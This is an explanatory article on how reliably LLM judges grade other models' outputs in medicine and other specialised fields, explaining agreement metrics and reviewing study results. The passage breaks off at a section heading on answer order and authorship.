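# How reliable are language models as judges of other models in specialised fields?

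## What is an LLM judge, and how is its reliability measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write responses to questions and instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades, compares or checks another model's output. Developers use LLM judges because qualified people are slow and expensive, and simple programs cannot grade free text well. The practice has spread quickly in medicine. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 7 eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

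*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes developers using LLM judges to measure a model's performance, to train it, and to label or generate data. When a judge is used in training, the new model learns to produce whatever the judge grades well, so the judge's blind spots can become part of the new model.

### What a judge receives and what it returns

The judge receives a task, such as a patient's question, and a candidate answer, the text or record of actions to be assessed. It usually also receives a rubric, a written list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness. Some designs add a reference answer that specialists accept as correct, or material to check the answer against, such as the patient's record or a clinical guideline. The judge returns a score, a label or a preference, and can also return an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

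Most judges are general-purpose models given written instructions. Of the 134 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 132 guided the judge with a prompt and only 10 trained it further. The most common judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, used in 34 studies.

LLM judging has three main formats. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on documents from a German university hospital.

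- **Pointwise judging** scores one answer on a scale. The judge reads a summary of a radiology report, together with the criterion that a summary should be succinct, and returns a score from 1 to 5.
- **Pairwise judging** chooses the better of two answers. The judge reads two discharge summaries for the same patient and names the better organised one, or declares a tie.
- **Pass-or-fail judging** reports whether a defined fault is present. The judge reads a section of a letter explaining cancer specialists' recommendations to a patient, and reports whether the section contains an error.

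A poor pointwise judge overrates or underrates a system, a poor pairwise judge picks the wrong system, and a poor pass-or-fail judge lets harmful text through or sends staff too many false alarms. Pakull and colleagues found that judges that came close to the specialists' standard in one format did not necessarily do so in another, so a hospital that wants a safety filter can learn little from how well a judge scores summaries.

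A pointwise score becomes a pass-or-fail verdict once someone sets a cut-off. For example, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) treated a score of 7 or below out of 10 as a flag on a clinical note. Moving the cut-off changes how many notes the judge flags but doesn't make it better at telling good notes from bad.

### Where the practice came from

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and published the first systematic study of the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to rank chat assistants on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Their test set, MT-Bench, had 80 two-part questions in categories such as writing, mathematics and the humanities. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better.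 On the first part of the questions, with ties excluded, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time and the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

That result made LLM judging respectable, but it concerned general questions and personal preference. In a specialised field, the judge has to decide whether an answer is correct, which takes specialist knowledge. An answer that recommends ten times the right dose of potassium reads as smoothly as a correct one. A judge that doesn't know the pharmacology may grade the answer on its grammar, layout and tone instead.

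Zheng and colleagues had already found a similar problem in mathematics. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to ten problems, in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Instructing it to work out the solution before grading cut the failures to 6, although it often copied mistakes from the answers it was grading into its own working. Having it solve the problem in a separate step, then showing it that solution as a reference answer, cut them to 3.

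This remedy worked because GPT-4 could already do the necessary mathematics. When a judge lacks the knowledge a question requires, its own reference answer is likely to contain the same gap, so someone who has that knowledge must write the reference.

### Consistency, agreement and discrimination

People who call a judge reliable may mean any of three properties. Consistency is giving the same verdict when assessing the same answer twice. Agreement is giving the same verdict as a specialist. Discrimination is giving different verdicts on good and bad answers. The vocabulary often causes confusion because, as Chehbouni and colleagues explain, measurement theory uses "reliability" only for stability under repetition, and "validity" for whether a score reflects what it is supposed to measure.

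Consistency is the easiest property to test because it doesn't require a specialist. The tester either reruns the judge or swaps the order of the two answers in a pairwise comparison. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of two discharge summaries, the share of reversed verdicts ranged from 17% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking to 34% for MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training. A judge that reverses a third of its verdicts when the order changes is of little use for choosing between two systems.

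High consistency is only weak evidence that a judge is accurate, since a judge that passes every answer is perfectly consistent. Fox and colleagues ran eight judge designs, all built on one GPT-family model, three times each. The designs repeated their verdict on the same clinical note 93.2% of the time, yet they did little better than chance at telling a complete note from a copy with a fact removed. Zheng and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency under order-swapping from 65% to 77.5%, but they could not tell whether its verdicts had also become more accurate.

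Measuring agreement requires ratings from specialists. Specialists also disagree among themselves, so a judge's agreement with them is most informative when compared with their agreement with one another on the same answers. Measuring discrimination between good and bad answers requires answers whose quality is already known, either because specialists have rated them or because a researcher has added an error to a sound answer.

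### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the specialist give the same verdict. Published figures for LLM judges in healthcare range from 66% to 96%. Its weakness is that two raters who both pass nearly every answer will almost always agree, even if neither has read the answers.

Cohen's kappa tries to remove the agreement that chance would produce:

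kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept their own overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance can be large. Li and colleagues cite a study of the judge DeepSeek-V3 in which raw agreement was 80% but kappa was only 0.59.

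*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) showed that percent agreement can be a poor measure of a judge's reliability, even on an easy task. Thirteen judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The small judge Llama 3 8B agreed with the human markers well over 80% of the time, but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human markers' score.

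Two other coefficients appear often in clinical studies. Gwet's coefficient corrects for chance agreement and is more stable than kappa when one verdict is rare. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between answers rather than from differences between raters.

Ordinary correlation measures only whether the judge and the specialist put the answers in the same order. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than the specialist does has a perfect correlation with the specialist but never gives the same score. That may be enough for ranking. In the trivia test of Thakur and colleagues, a crude program that searched each response for the reference answer ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But its Scott's pi was only 0.64, so it would be a poor way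 to decide whether any particular answer was safe.

### Detection, false alarms and the 100-answer example

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or sensitivity, is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags. Neither rate means much alone. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in records of a simulated customer-support agent and gave the records to several judges. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 99% of the faulty records, but it also flagged all 100 sound ones.

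Suppose specialists assess 100 answers and fail 10. Judge A passes all 100. Judge B fails 8 of the 10 bad answers and 9 of the 90 good ones.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged (detection rate) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Good answers flagged (false-alarm rate) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.89 | 0.86 |
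| Detection minus false alarms | 0 | 0.70 |

Judge A agrees with the specialists on all 90 good answers and none of the bad ones. Judge B agrees on 81 good answers and 8 bad ones, 89 in all. Judge A therefore has the higher percent agreement, even though it rated every answer good.

Kappa correctly ranks Judge B above Judge A. Judge B flags 17 of the 100 answers and the specialists fail 10. By chance, Judge B and the specialists would both fail an answer 1.7% of the time (0.10 × 0.17) and both pass it 74.7% of the time (0.90 × 0.83), so their expected agreement is 76.4%. Their observed agreement is 89%, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. For Judge A, the expected and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

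However, kappa can fall towards zero when one verdict is rare, even for a judge that handles the rare cases well, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. If Judge B's detection rate stays at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 10%, its kappa is 0.70 when half the answers are bad, 0.53 when a tenth are, and 0.12 when one in a hundred is. Two studies with different shares of bad answers can therefore report very different kappas for equally good judges.

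Gwet's coefficient avoids that collapse, but in this example both judges score high on it, and the idle one scores slightly higher. This is because the coefficient still measures agreement, which on a lopsided set comes mostly from the common verdict. In the tests by Pakull and colleagues, the judge that caught the most serious errors, a version of Qwen3-235B with detailed rules in its prompt, flagged 90% of them but had the lowest Gwet coefficient of any pass-or-fail judge, 0.52. That low coefficient reflected a real fault, since the judge raised many false alarms. A reader needs the detection and false-alarm rates to tell whether a coefficient reflects how well the judge finds errors or mostly the common verdict.

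The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's J, does not depend on the share of bad answers. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing between judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which gives the same information on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In one of their cases, which closely resembles the example above, 8.3% of 1,000 responses were safety violations. One judge was right on 90% of the responses and detected 57% of the violations. Another was right on 85% but detected 76% of the violations, and had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

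Their argument for J rests on what happens when a judge compares two models. If a share x of a model's answers is bad, the judge will report:

reported share = detection rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

With Judge B, a model whose answers are 10% bad appears to be 17% bad, and a model whose answers are 20% bad appears to be 24% bad. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, which is the true gap multiplied by J. With Judge A, the two models would appear equally bad. The calculation assumes the judge treats both models' answers alike. That assumption fails if the judge has self-preference, meaning it scores its own answers or those of related models higher than they deserve.

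A better measure improves the odds of choosing the best judge but doesn't guarantee it. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy.

### Paired discrimination

A judge may flag certain kinds of case, such as refused refunds or high-risk prescriptions, whatever the answer says, and so appear to detect faults in them. Mohammadi showed this with a judge built on Qwen2.5 14B, which received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The faults were planted in steps that left the reply unchanged, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty records, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same records just as often.

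Paired discrimination removes this effect by comparing each faulty answer with a sound version that is otherwise identical. Researchers report it in two forms.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses the difference in flag rates, a measure it adopts from Mohammadi. This is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty version, minus the number in which it flags only the sound one, divided by the total number of pairs. A judge that flags at random has an expected score of 0. If a judge flags only the faulty version in 75 of 100 pairs, only the sound version in 5, and both or neither in 20, it scores 0.70.

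Paired AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the judge's scores to measure how often it rates the faulty version worse than the sound one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Fox and colleagues use a similar measure, the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order plus half the share of ties. In the same 100 pairs, the judge orders 75 correctly and ties 20, which gives (75 + 10) / 100 = 0.85. For a judge that returns only yes or no, this measure equals one half plus half the difference in flag rates.

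Both forms are called paired discrimination in the literature, so results are easy to misread. A value of 0.60 is strong for the difference in flag rates, where chance is 0, but weak for the ordering, where chance is 0.5. When a judge gives graded scores, the ordering can also show an ability to tell notes apart that the flag rates miss. For example, if the judge gives the sound note 9 and the faulty note 8, and only scores of 7 or below count as a flag, the pair adds nothing to the difference in flag rates but counts as a success in the ordering.

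In the study by Ghafouri, which planted errors in a clinical agent's actions, gpt-oss 120B flagged 96% of the faulty records and Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% when given the full record. But gpt-oss 120B also flagged 14% of the sound records, against 3% for Gemma. The difference in flag rates was 0.77 for gpt-oss 120B and 0.81 for Gemma, and the paired AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.94. The margins of error overlap, so the two judges are about equally accurate on these measures. The 11-point lead in detection mostly reflects gpt-oss 120B's tendency to flag more records, whether faulty or sound.

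Paired tests use a faulty answer and a sound version of the same answer. The sound version is available only in an experiment, so Fox and colleagues treat their paired result as an upper limit on how well a judge can do. In real use, the judge sees one answer, and how far its warning can be trusted also depends on how common faults are. Ghafouri calculated that 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 5% of records contained a fault, but only 25% would be right if 1% did.

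## How often do LLM judges agree with specialists?

Li and colleagues found a median agreement of 83% between LLM judges and specialists across 13 healthcare studies that reported percent agreement. Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. Thirteen reported the correlation between the judge's scores and the specialists' scores, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69.

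These figures come from a small part of the 134 studies in the review, and the tasks have little in common. The highest agreement, 96%, came from a panel of four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. The lowest, 66%, came from GPT-5.2, which judged whether the standard concept assigned to a biomedical term was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Li and colleagues did not pool the results into a single estimate because the studies differ in task, judge, rubric and human standard. Although the median fairly describes the published results, it poorly predicts agreement on any particular task.

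### Agreement with which specialists?

GPT-4 Turbo's measured agreement with specialists depended on how the specialists' verdicts were combined. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, one of the judges in the review, compare pairs of summaries of patients' questions, health information and doctor-patient conversations. Four medical experts compared 246 of the same pairs, and could choose either summary or declare a tie. GPT-4 Turbo matched at least one expert 83% of the time but, according to Li and colleagues, matched the majority only 51%.

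The experts' disagreement with one another accounts for most of that drop. All four gave the same verdict on only 19% of the pairs. On the other 81%, they gave at least two of the three possible verdicts between them, so a program choosing at random would match one of them at least two times in three. Over the whole set, random choice would match at least one expert at least 60% of the time:

(0.19 × 1/3) + (0.81 × 2/3) ≈ 0.60

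Random choice would match a majority verdict about 33% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo's 51% on the second standard was about 18 points above chance. Its 83% on the first standard was at most 23 points above chance, which makes it hardly better evidence of skill than the 51%.

The "at least one expert" standard is also easier to meet when the experts disagree more, so the judge scores best on the cases where the right verdict is least clear. A verdict counts as a success even if three of the four experts rejected it.

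### Clinical summaries and surgical patients' questions

Some of the best evidence for LLM judges concerns summaries of patient records. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 200 summaries that language models had written for doctors about to see a patient. Each summary covered the patient's previous three to five visits. Seven physicians had scored the summaries on a nine-item rubric that included accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and the use of stigmatising language. The researchers used 160 summaries to develop their judges and 40 to test them.

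The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, with five worked examples in its prompt. Its intraclass correlation with the physicians was 0.818, compared with 0.867 among the physicians themselves in the earlier study that developed the rubric. Replacing one of the physicians with o3-mini did not significantly change the coefficient. Each evaluation took o3-mini 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while a physician needed about 10 minutes.

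This comparison was between the judge's median score over seven runs and the median score of seven physicians. Medians cancel out much of the noise in individual scores, so a single run would probably agree less closely with a single physician. The judge's scores were also slightly biased in one direction. Their median difference from the physicians' scores was zero, but at least a quarter differed by a point or more in that direction. The judge's intraclass correlation fell to 0.710 on a second task, which used 31 lists of diagnoses drawn from another hospital's records.

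Other judges in the study did worse. The physicians gave one summary a median score of 2 out of 5 for synthesis, or how well it drew the facts together. GPT-4o gave it 5 for grouping medical themes well. o3-mini gave it 2, because it listed loosely related facts without prioritising them for the emergency doctor who would read it. Croxford and colleagues also trained two open models on the physicians' scores. The small Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.332 to 0.560, but the larger Mixtral 8x22B gained little. Neither matched o3-mini, which had no such training.

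Agreement was also high in a study of real patients at the Mayo Clinic. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) examined 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and an AI assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

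The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the same steps. Its prompt contained worked examples and rules for borderline cases, and it could consult approved clinical material. It chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. It flagged 322 (90%) of the 357 replies that the physicians found fault with, and 50 (5%) of the 928 that they accepted. The judge rated half of those 50 replies as relevant but not specific enough, for example because they didn't address the timing or technique that the patient had asked about.

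The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge did, so the judge may have favoured its answers. Any such leniency should have led the judge to miss faults that the physicians had marked, but it missed only 10% of them. A bigger uncertainty is that the physicians' "incorrect" category included both bad medical advice and questions that the assistant failed to answer because it had found no relevant material. Noticing an unanswered question takes no medical training, so 90% may overstate how well the judge detects clinical errors.

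### Dietetics, mental health and primary care in Rwanda

Agreement was much lower when specialists chose between two fluent answers to an open-ended question. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's choices with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read 25 questions from its own field and chose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

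Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with specialists to 68% and 64% respectively. This is weak evidence that the instruction helps, because each field had only 25 questions, so a single question changes the agreement rate by four percentage points.

Szymanski and colleagues then put the same questions to people without specialist training. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, close to the 85% agreement with human voters that Zheng and colleagues found on general questions. The researchers suspect that developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences, though they didn't test this. In their written explanations, specialists objected to misleading claims about nutrients and to diagnoses based on a few vague symptoms, faults that GPT-4 often overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while some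 psychologists preferred short answers because too much information could worry the patient.

The study also measured agreement on particular qualities. On accuracy, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time but with the dietitians only 56%. On professional standards, it agreed with the psychologists 64% of the time and with the dietitians 80%. Each percentage rests on roughly ten comparisons, too few to establish that a judge is better at judging one quality than another.

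A larger study with newer judges also found weak agreement. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) used 524 replies to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Local clinicians and five language models wrote the replies. Six Rwandan general practitioners rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical consensus, reasoning, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Five LLM judges rated the same replies.

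The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this test on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and gpt-oss on none. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight. Pakull and colleagues note that hospital governance bodies may consult judges' scores when they select a model, so such differences can affect which systems reach patients.

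Even Claude's passes on four criteria are limited evidence that it agrees with the clinicians, because a judge can match their average while scoring individual replies quite differently. On individual replies, the average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.53 between two judges. Because the judges agreed with one another more than with the clinicians, agreement among several models is not good evidence that specialists would agree with them.

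Nearly all the judges gave every reply a perfect score on demographic bias, although the clinicians' ratings varied. On the 108 replies assessed in Kinyarwanda, the gap between judge and clinicians was 0.24 points wider than in English for MedGemma and 0.12 points wider for GPT-5, but 0.13 points narrower for gpt-oss.

The contrast with the Mayo Clinic result has several possible causes. Williams and colleagues gave every judge the same fairly simple prompt, with the rubric and four worked examples but no Rwandan clinical guidelines. Collaco and colleagues supplied clinical material and refined their prompt on 132 practice questions. Their judge also chose among four categories with written definitions, while the judges in the Rwandan study rated replies on 11 five-point scales. The two studies cannot show how much of the difference comes from the extra help and how much from the easier task.

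### Which criteria produce agreement

In a study of safety judging by Diekmann and colleagues (2025), the same judges rated the same answers on eight criteria, which makes the effect of the criterion easier to see. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) describe the study in *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare. Four models each answered 270 questions from patients, giving 1,080 answers. Three experts labelled each answer, and the median of their labels was the standard. The judges were Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Prometheus 2 (a model trained for judging) and two medical models, OpenBioLLM 70B and Med42 8B.

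| Criterion | Average share of answers on which the five judges matched the experts' label |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 99% |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 98% |
| Bias | 97% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% |
| Likelihood of harm | 79% |
| Extent of possible harm | 70% |
| Missing content | 68% |
| Empathy | 49% |

The highest figures need some caution because serious faults were rare in these answers, so a judge could match the experts on many of them by passing everything. Diekmann and colleagues therefore wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the medical consensus. The judges flagged almost all of them, with one failure on a subtle misstatement about how Kyasanur Forest disease spreads. They were evidently not just approving everything, but an answer that contradicts the consensus is probably easier to catch than one wrong detail in an otherwise correct answer.

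Judges also do well when they check one fact at a time against a record. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that splits a hospital summary into statements, retrieves the relevant parts of the patient's record and asks a model whether the record supports each statement. Its best version agreed with clinicians on 93% of whole sentences and 89% of smaller claims. They also describe a study in which Llama 2 70B looked for contradictions within clinical notes. The model's kappa with human reviewers was 1.00 for the patient's gender and 0.79 for age, but only 0.32 for body parts.

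Agreement probably varies because these criteria differ in how much the judge must know or infer beyond the text. If a note calls the patient a man in one paragraph and a woman in the next, the judge can detect the contradiction from the text alone. To notice missing content, it has to know what a good answer should contain. To rate possible harm, it must also predict what a patient would do after reading the answer and what would happen next. Empathy depends on how a particular reader would take the words, and the judge has no record of that to check against.

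Newer judges still have difficulty identifying harmful responses. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested judges on chatbots' handling of suicide risk, using the labels "best practice", "suboptimal" and "high potential for harm". GPT-4o and individual clinicians gave the same label in 83% of 1,350 comparisons. In 4.5% of comparisons, only the clinician chose "high potential for harm", and in 3.9% only GPT-4o did. When the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm", Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave that label in 77% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 85%.

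The pattern has exceptions. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between DeepSeek-R1 and human raters on one part of a rubric for psychological safety. In a different study of counselling replies, the correlation for GPT-4o was only 0.48. Narrow tasks can also be hard, since the 66% at the bottom of the range came from a choice among four labels. Agreement seems to be higher when the judge can assess a criterion from the material provided, using distinctions it can reliably draw.

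### Rating whole answers or single sentences

The amount of text being rated also affects agreement, for the specialists as well as for the judge. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 100 questions from real patients, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Three of six physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by rating up to six of its sentences one by one. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, a version of kappa that assumes chance would produce every rating equally often.

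| Criterion | Physicians' agreement on whole answers | Physicians' agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Rating answers sentence by sentence raised agreement on correctness, because a long answer can mix true and false statements and raters may weigh the mixture differently. It lowered agreement on relevance, which often depends on how a sentence fits into the rest of the answer. For risks, the gain in agreement nearly disappeared when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no verdict for each answer, which gave a kappa of 0.27. The physicians rated nearly all the sentences correct, and Randolph's kappa does not adjust for this imbalance, so the 0.90 is high partly because there were few errors to disagree about.

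Rating single sentences instead of whole answers also changed which answers scored highest. When physicians rated whole answers, those written by other physicians scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness and GPT-4's scored 0.92. When they rated single sentences, the scores were 0.99 and 0.98. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters had mistaken length and elaboration for correctness. If so, an LLM judge that agreed closely with the whole-answer ratings would have reproduced that mistake.

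The judge in this study, GPT-4o, received the same two sets of instructions. It agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with one another, and sometimes better. Sentence-level instructions improved its agreement on correctness when it used a three-point scale, but reduced its agreement on all three criteria when the researchers converted the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict for the answer. Rating smaller pieces therefore helps only with some criteria, and the gain can depend on how the ratings are combined.

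### What specialists' disagreement does to the figures

When specialists disagree with one another, even a perfect judge will disagree with some of them. Suppose that every comparison between two answers has a right verdict, and that each specialist finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two specialists agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between two specialists = p² + (1 − p)²

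Across both fields, the specialists in the study by Szymanski and colleagues agreed with one another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a p of about 0.84. A judge that was always right would then agree with any one specialist only 84% of the time. If researchers compared it with the majority of three such specialists, it would agree 93% of the time, because the majority would be right more often than any one member:

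probability that the majority of three is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

The judge would be the same in both cases, and only the standard would have improved. Real specialists share training and habits, so their errors are not independent, and a question of preference may have no right verdict. The calculation still shows why a figure based on a panel's median or consensus, like those reported by Croxford and colleagues and by Collaco and colleagues, is not comparable with one based on individual specialists.

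A judge can agree with specialists as often as they agree with one another and still be wrong in many cases. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, agreement between physicians rating whole answers on the communication of risks had a kappa of only 0.24, so matching that level would not show that a judge is reliable.

Discussion among specialists can produce a cleaner standard, but it hides how uncertain they were. In the Rwandan study, two clinicians rated each reply independently, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Williams and colleagues kept no record of how these discussions changed the scores, so their standard doesn't show how often the clinicians first disagreed.

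Some disagreements may also come from specialists' mistakes. Genovese and colleagues describe a test in which a judge built on GPT-4o flagged an answer about asthma for including medicines that do not treat it, an error that human reviewers had missed. A simple agreement score would have counted that correct verdict against the judge.

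## What can a high agreement figure hide?

An agreement figure averages over many verdicts, so a judge can score well on it and still be badly wrong on one criterion or one kind of text. Pakull and colleagues looked for such errors in routine German documents from University Hospital Essen.

They tested six judges that a hospital can run on its own computers, since European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. The judges were Qwen3-235B in two versions (Instruct, and Thinking, which reasons before it answers), gpt-oss 120B, Qwen3-Next 80B, MedGemma 27B and Magistral Small. Specialists had already rated four sets of documents:

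| Documents | Format | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise, 7 criteria | 3 or 4 clinicians |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Pointwise, 10 criteria | At least 4 raters |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by Qwen3-235B Instruct | Pairwise, 5 criteria | 4 clinicians |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Pass-or-fail | 2 oncologists |

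The researchers tried four configurations. The baseline prompt contained the criteria as the specialists had seen them. The second added the detailed written rules used to train the specialists, and the third added example ratings. In the fourth, three of the judges voted.

### Replacing the specialists with a judge

The researchers compared a judge's verdict on each item with the specialists' consensus to see which decisions would change if the judge replaced the specialists. For each format, they used a judge that had done comparatively well.

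| Format | Judge | Effect of the replacement | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | gpt-oss 120B with examples | Different rating category | 57.2% (48.5–64.8%) |
| Pairwise | gpt-oss 120B with examples | Different winner | 41.7% (26.9–58.4%) |
| Pass-or-fail | Qwen3-235B Instruct with rules | Major or critical error missed | 10% (5–18%) |

Some decisions would also change if a single clinician replaced the panel. In the pairwise task, the benchmark for a clinician's accuracy against the majority was 91%, so a judge that changes 42% of the winners is far worse than a clinician. The pointwise figure is harder to interpret because the human benchmark on the nursing summaries was itself an average error of 0.82 points on a five-point scale. A different category there often reflects only ordinary disagreement.

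The direction of the pointwise changes is stronger evidence against the judge. Random disagreement would raise scores about as often as it lowered them, but gpt-oss 120B mostly erred in one direction on each criterion. It rated nearly every report summary too high for succinctness, by 1.31 points on average. It also overrated accuracy, by 0.66 points on the report summaries and 0.56 on the nursing summaries. It underrated thoroughness, by 0.48 and 1.05 points respectively. Anyone relying on these scores would think the summaries more accurate and concise, but less complete, than the specialists did. Overrating accuracy is the most dangerous of these errors because it can make a summary with wrong facts look safe.

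The 10% miss rate is a best case because it comes from the judge with the highest detection rate. MedGemma, given the same rules, missed 87% of the major and critical errors.

### How pointwise agreement could still look human-level

On the nursing summaries, the judges' agreement with the specialists ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 on Gwet's coefficient. The specialists' agreement with one another on the five-point criteria was 0.80, so some judges appeared to do as well as the specialists or better.

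This is partly because these figures pool many criteria. Every judge scored above 0.9 on whether a nursing summary was comprehensible, organised and succinct, but none scored above 0.68 on accuracy. A hospital that looked only at the pooled figure would miss the weakness on accuracy, which is probably the criterion that matters most to patients.

The coefficient also gives partial credit for near misses. With the quadratic weights that Pakull and colleagues used, two ratings one point apart on a five-point scale count as 94% agreement (1 − 1/16). Suppose that the specialists give every summary a 4 and the judge gives every summary a 5. They never agree, and the judge cannot tell any summary from any other. Gwet's formula puts chance agreement at 0.469 in this case, so the coefficient is:

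(0.9375 − 0.469) / (1 − 0.469) ≈ 0.88

A judge that always scores one point too high can still reach 0.88 on Gwet's coefficient, which researchers commonly interpret as "almost perfect" agreement. Cohen's kappa with the same weights would be 0 in that case. With Gwet's coefficient, the error shows up only in the average distance between the judge's scores and the specialists'. On the report summaries, the best judges reached a coefficient of 0.87, but every judge's average error was significantly worse than the human benchmark of 0.53 points.

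### Cases on which the specialists were unanimous

Pakull and colleagues also sorted the items by how far the specialists agreed with one another. They compared the distribution of the judge's ratings with that of the specialists' ratings using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. In pointwise judging, the divergence was greatest on the items where the specialists were unanimous, which is where a judge has the least reason to disagree with them.

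This result depends partly on the measure. If all the specialists choose 4, any other score from the judge counts as a large divergence, but if they are split between 3, 4 and 5, most possible scores fall within their range. The judges' average error relative to the specialists was slightly smaller on the unanimous items than on the disputed ones. The judges departed from clear verdicts, but the study doesn't show that their scores were furthest off there.

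*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the source of this measure, gives a clearer example from outside medicine. Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and five people had labelled each pair. Over the whole set, the model's agreement with the majority label was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, and the people's agreement with one another was 0.70. But on the 58% of pairs where all five people gave the same label, the model gave a different one 11% of the time. Its overall score still looked human-level because people disagreed so much on the remaining pairs, which lowered the human score it was compared with.

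### The order and authorship of the answers

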